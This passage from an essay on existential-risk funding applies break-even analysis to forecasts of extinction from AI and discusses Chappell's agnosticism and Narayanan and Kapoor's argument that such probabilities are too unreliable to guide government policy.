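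Disputes about whether a project raises or lowers the risk also tend to mix several of these sources. Engineers could find out how easily someone might misuse an asteroid deflection system, but they couldn't measure how likely a government is to try in the next century. Someone who expects a government to try will oppose the system whatever the engineers find.

### Break-even analysis

Some disputes that nobody can settle don't affect the decision, and break-even analysis can identify them. A funder takes one uncertain input, holds the others fixed, and works out the value at which the better choice changes. She then checks whether the competing estimates fall on opposite sides of that value. If they don't, this decision doesn't require settling the dispute.

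To do as much good as bednets for people alive now, $1 billion has to lower extinction risk by at least 1 in 32,000. The effect is the baseline multiplied by the share of the risk that the money removes, so

break-even baseline = (1 ÷ 32,000) ÷ share removed

The earlier studies give four medians for the risk from AI to compare with it: 0.12% from the 2023 sceptics, 0.38% from the 2022 superforecasters, 3% from the 2022 AI specialists and 20% from the 2023 worried group. (The 2023 figures include unrecoverable collapse, which the table treats as extinction.)

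| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Break-even baseline | Groups whose median is above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | All four |
| 1% | 0.31% | Superforecasters, AI specialists, worried group |
| 0.1% | 3.1% | Worried group |
| 0.01% | 31% | None |

In the first and last rows, a 170-fold disagreement about the baseline risk from AI makes no difference to the decision. If the money removes more than about 2.6% of the risk, all four groups should fund the project, and if it removes less than about 0.016%, none of them should. The baseline affects the decision only between those limits. Most of the public argument is about the baseline, but a tenfold error in the share of risk removed changes the result as much as a tenfold error in the baseline, and the share is the input that studies of intermediate steps could help estimate.

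Some sceptics disagree with their opponents less about the decision than about the probability. One told Rosenberg and colleagues, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another called the danger "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". If $1 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, a baseline of 1% is well above the break-even figure of 0.31%, so the first sceptic should fund the same project as someone who puts the risk at 20%.

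Chappell reaches a similar view from what he calls x-risk (existential risk) agnosticism. He spreads his credence over humanity's record of survival, expert opinion and the arguments about each danger, as he does over models of the future, and any risk from about 0.1% to 5% this century seems reasonable to him. He leans towards 1% but admits that the numbers are basically made up. He compares the situation to living near a nuclear power station, where he would put the chance of a disastrous failure in his lifetime below 1 in 1,000 but still want the station to employ safety engineers. He thinks complete indifference to extinction would require extreme confidence that it won't happen, perhaps a risk below 1 in a million.

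This is a good argument for spending something, but how much depends on where in the range the risk lies. Counting only present lives, and valuing each at what it costs to save a life with bednets, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth $320 million if the baseline is 0.1%, $3.2 billion if it is 1% and $16 billion if it is 5%. If the baseline is 1 in a million, it is worth $320,000. An agnostic would therefore fund a modest research programme without further thought, but would have to choose a number within the range before spending $1 billion. Chappell thinks that devoting 0.001% of the world's resources to these risks would be imprudently low, which is about $1 billion a year if "resources" means yearly world output.

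Break-even analysis is less useful when people disagree about whether an intervention raises or lowers extinction risk. But a funder can still calculate how probable a backfire would have to be to change her mind, which at least gives her and her critics a narrower question to discuss.

### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction from AI. They say a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a record of good judgement, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI. Insurers have data on past accidents, and choosing different data might change a driver's estimated risk by only 20%. Astronomers can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts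 to large ones. There is no similar event or accepted theory for AI, so forecasters rely on intuition. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure at least a hundred times lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about rare events. They compare a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that, if the two forecast different sets of events, identifying the better one would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

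The problem is easier than that suggests, because someone could collect the second forecaster's 1% answers and count how many of the events happened. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the probability that none occurred would be only 5%, so finding that none did would suggest that her answers were too high. The more serious difficulty is that nobody has 300 past events that resemble extinction by AI, and a forecaster who is accurate about other rare events may not be accurate about this one.

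Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts are too high, partly because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to work on it or to forecast it. They add that the log score rewards very unsure forecasters for reporting their average, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should say about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a median might be closer to what people mean by their true belief. But a funder who uses expected value needs the average.

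Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can't reasonably reject, and that a guess doesn't qualify. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would certainly burden some people in order to prevent a speculative danger. It is therefore up to the people who propose such restrictions to defend their numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts, so most of their criticism doesn't apply to a foundation that spends its own money on safety research.

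They want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies break even with no effect on extinction risk, so people can support them without agreeing on any probability. Better surveillance for new diseases might qualify, since it would also help against ordinary outbreaks. But a policy whose costs exceed its everyday benefits would fail this test even if the risk of extinction were 20%.

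Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should help if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. This is a fair objection, because the claim that restrictions would backfire is itself a forecast about a unique event and needs the same support as the forecasts Narayanan and Kapoor reject. The objection doesn't affect their point about justifying coercion, because a presumption in favour of liberty doesn't require an estimate of the risk.

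Another reader thought the probabilities were useless because policy depends on what an intervention would change. People can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, and for climate change they can describe a world that makes no special effort to cut emissions. AI has no clear equivalent, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them, so some safety work happens in any realistic future. This is a real defect in forecasts of the baseline, but a government deciding on a particular law only has to compare the risk with and without that law, and both cases can include ordinary commercial safety work.
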